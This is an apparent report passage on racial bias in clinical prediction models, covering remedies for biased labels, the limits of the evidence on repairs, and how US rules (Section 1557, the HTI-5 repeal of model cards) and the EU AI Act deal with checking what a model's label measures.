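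The best evidence on cost comes from appointment scheduling, where an explicit goal of equal waiting times removed the racial disparity with no significant rise in cost. An explicit goal still requires an unbiased estimate of risk. If doctors find only half of the cases in one group, a patient from that group with a true risk of 8% may score 4%, and the clinic will refuse the referral even if everyone has agreed to refer patients whose risk is 5% or higher.

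### Suspending a model

Suspending a model stops any harm it does, but someone must still make the decisions it informed, often the people whose past choices biased it. The triage and heart-attack studies showed that unaided staff also miss many seriously ill patients. Unless a model is doing obvious harm, a hospital should therefore compare the model's choices with those of unaided staff, using the same measure of need for both. The playbook also recommends that a senior manager take charge of the hospital's list of algorithms and repeat the audits.

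### Have repairs changed patients' care?

None of the studies of these remedies followed patients after a hospital replaced a biased model with a repaired one. The label experiments compared which patients different models would have selected. Studies of the other corrections tested them on hidden, simulated or artificial outcomes, or on old survey data. Raising the share of Black patients above a cut-off improves health only if staff enrol those patients and the programme helps them.

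The closest evidence comes from studies of TriageGO and the Colorado child-welfare tool. Racial gaps narrowed in both, but each study compared having a new tool with not having it, so neither can show how much a better label adds. A hospital system could measure this by randomly assigning some clinics the old score and others the repaired one, then comparing their patients' health a year later.

### The US rule on discrimination

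Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. As issued in 2024, the US health department's regulation under this section forbids hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools", which include paper scoring forms as well as machine learning. From May 2025, they also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of the protected characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

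The duty to search therefore concerns inputs. The spending score left out race, so a hospital could complete the search without finding the score. The general ban could still apply to the score, but usually only after someone else discovers the bias and complains. The regulation doesn't require anyone to compare a label with what patients need. It may encourage hospitals to delete race from a model like the diabetes one, where including race helps, while leaving a biased label in place.

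American employment law comes closer to checking the target. Obermeyer and colleagues point to *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against minimum height and weight requirements for prison staff. The prison system wanted strong employees, but it used size as a proxy instead of testing strength, and this excluded many women. The same argument applies to a hospital that uses cost as a proxy for illness. But the case was about hiring, and it helps only people who can sue.

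### US transparency rules for health-record software

Hospitals need federally certified record software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that since January 2025, makers of certified software that offers a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about the tool. These include its intended use, the data it learned from, its known risks and how well it performs. The makers also had to manage the tool's risks.

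A hospital could use this "model card" to compare a tool's purpose with its training data, which is the first step towards spotting a bad label. The rule didn't require the developer to make that comparison. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the rule applied only to tools that developers supply as part of certified software.

The health department has repealed the requirement through a rule known as HTI-5. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the final rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, whereas the December 2025 proposal would have removed 34. The final rule still removes the model card requirement, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from a few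 provisions that follow on 1 January, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The old requirement therefore still stands in early December.

According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the department's reason was that nobody had shown that the cards were clinically useful. A list of 31 facts may well be useless to a doctor in the middle of a shift, but it is more useful to an auditor. Hospitals that want the information will have to ask for it in their purchase contracts.

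### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Their developers must examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. This requirement comes closer to a check of the label than anything else in the laws described here. A developer who trains a triage model on admissions would have to write down that admission is used as a measure of urgency, and a regulator could then question that assumption.

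The Act doesn't say how to test that assumption. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, note that the law doesn't define how to detect bias, and that policy focuses heavily on whether the data include enough people from each group. Using seven data sets, they separately tested the effects of removing members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, up to the entire group, and of changing some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. Removing people did less harm than researchers usually assume. Biased labels could do far more harm, especially when other inputs revealed who belonged to the group.

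The experiment treats the original labels as correct, which is doubtful for at least one data set because it records reoffending. Even so, the experiment suggests that a developer could put most of its effort into collecting a representative sample and still miss the main problem.

Under the original Act, these duties would begin for triage systems on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The proposed delay doesn't add a test of whether the label matches patients' needs.
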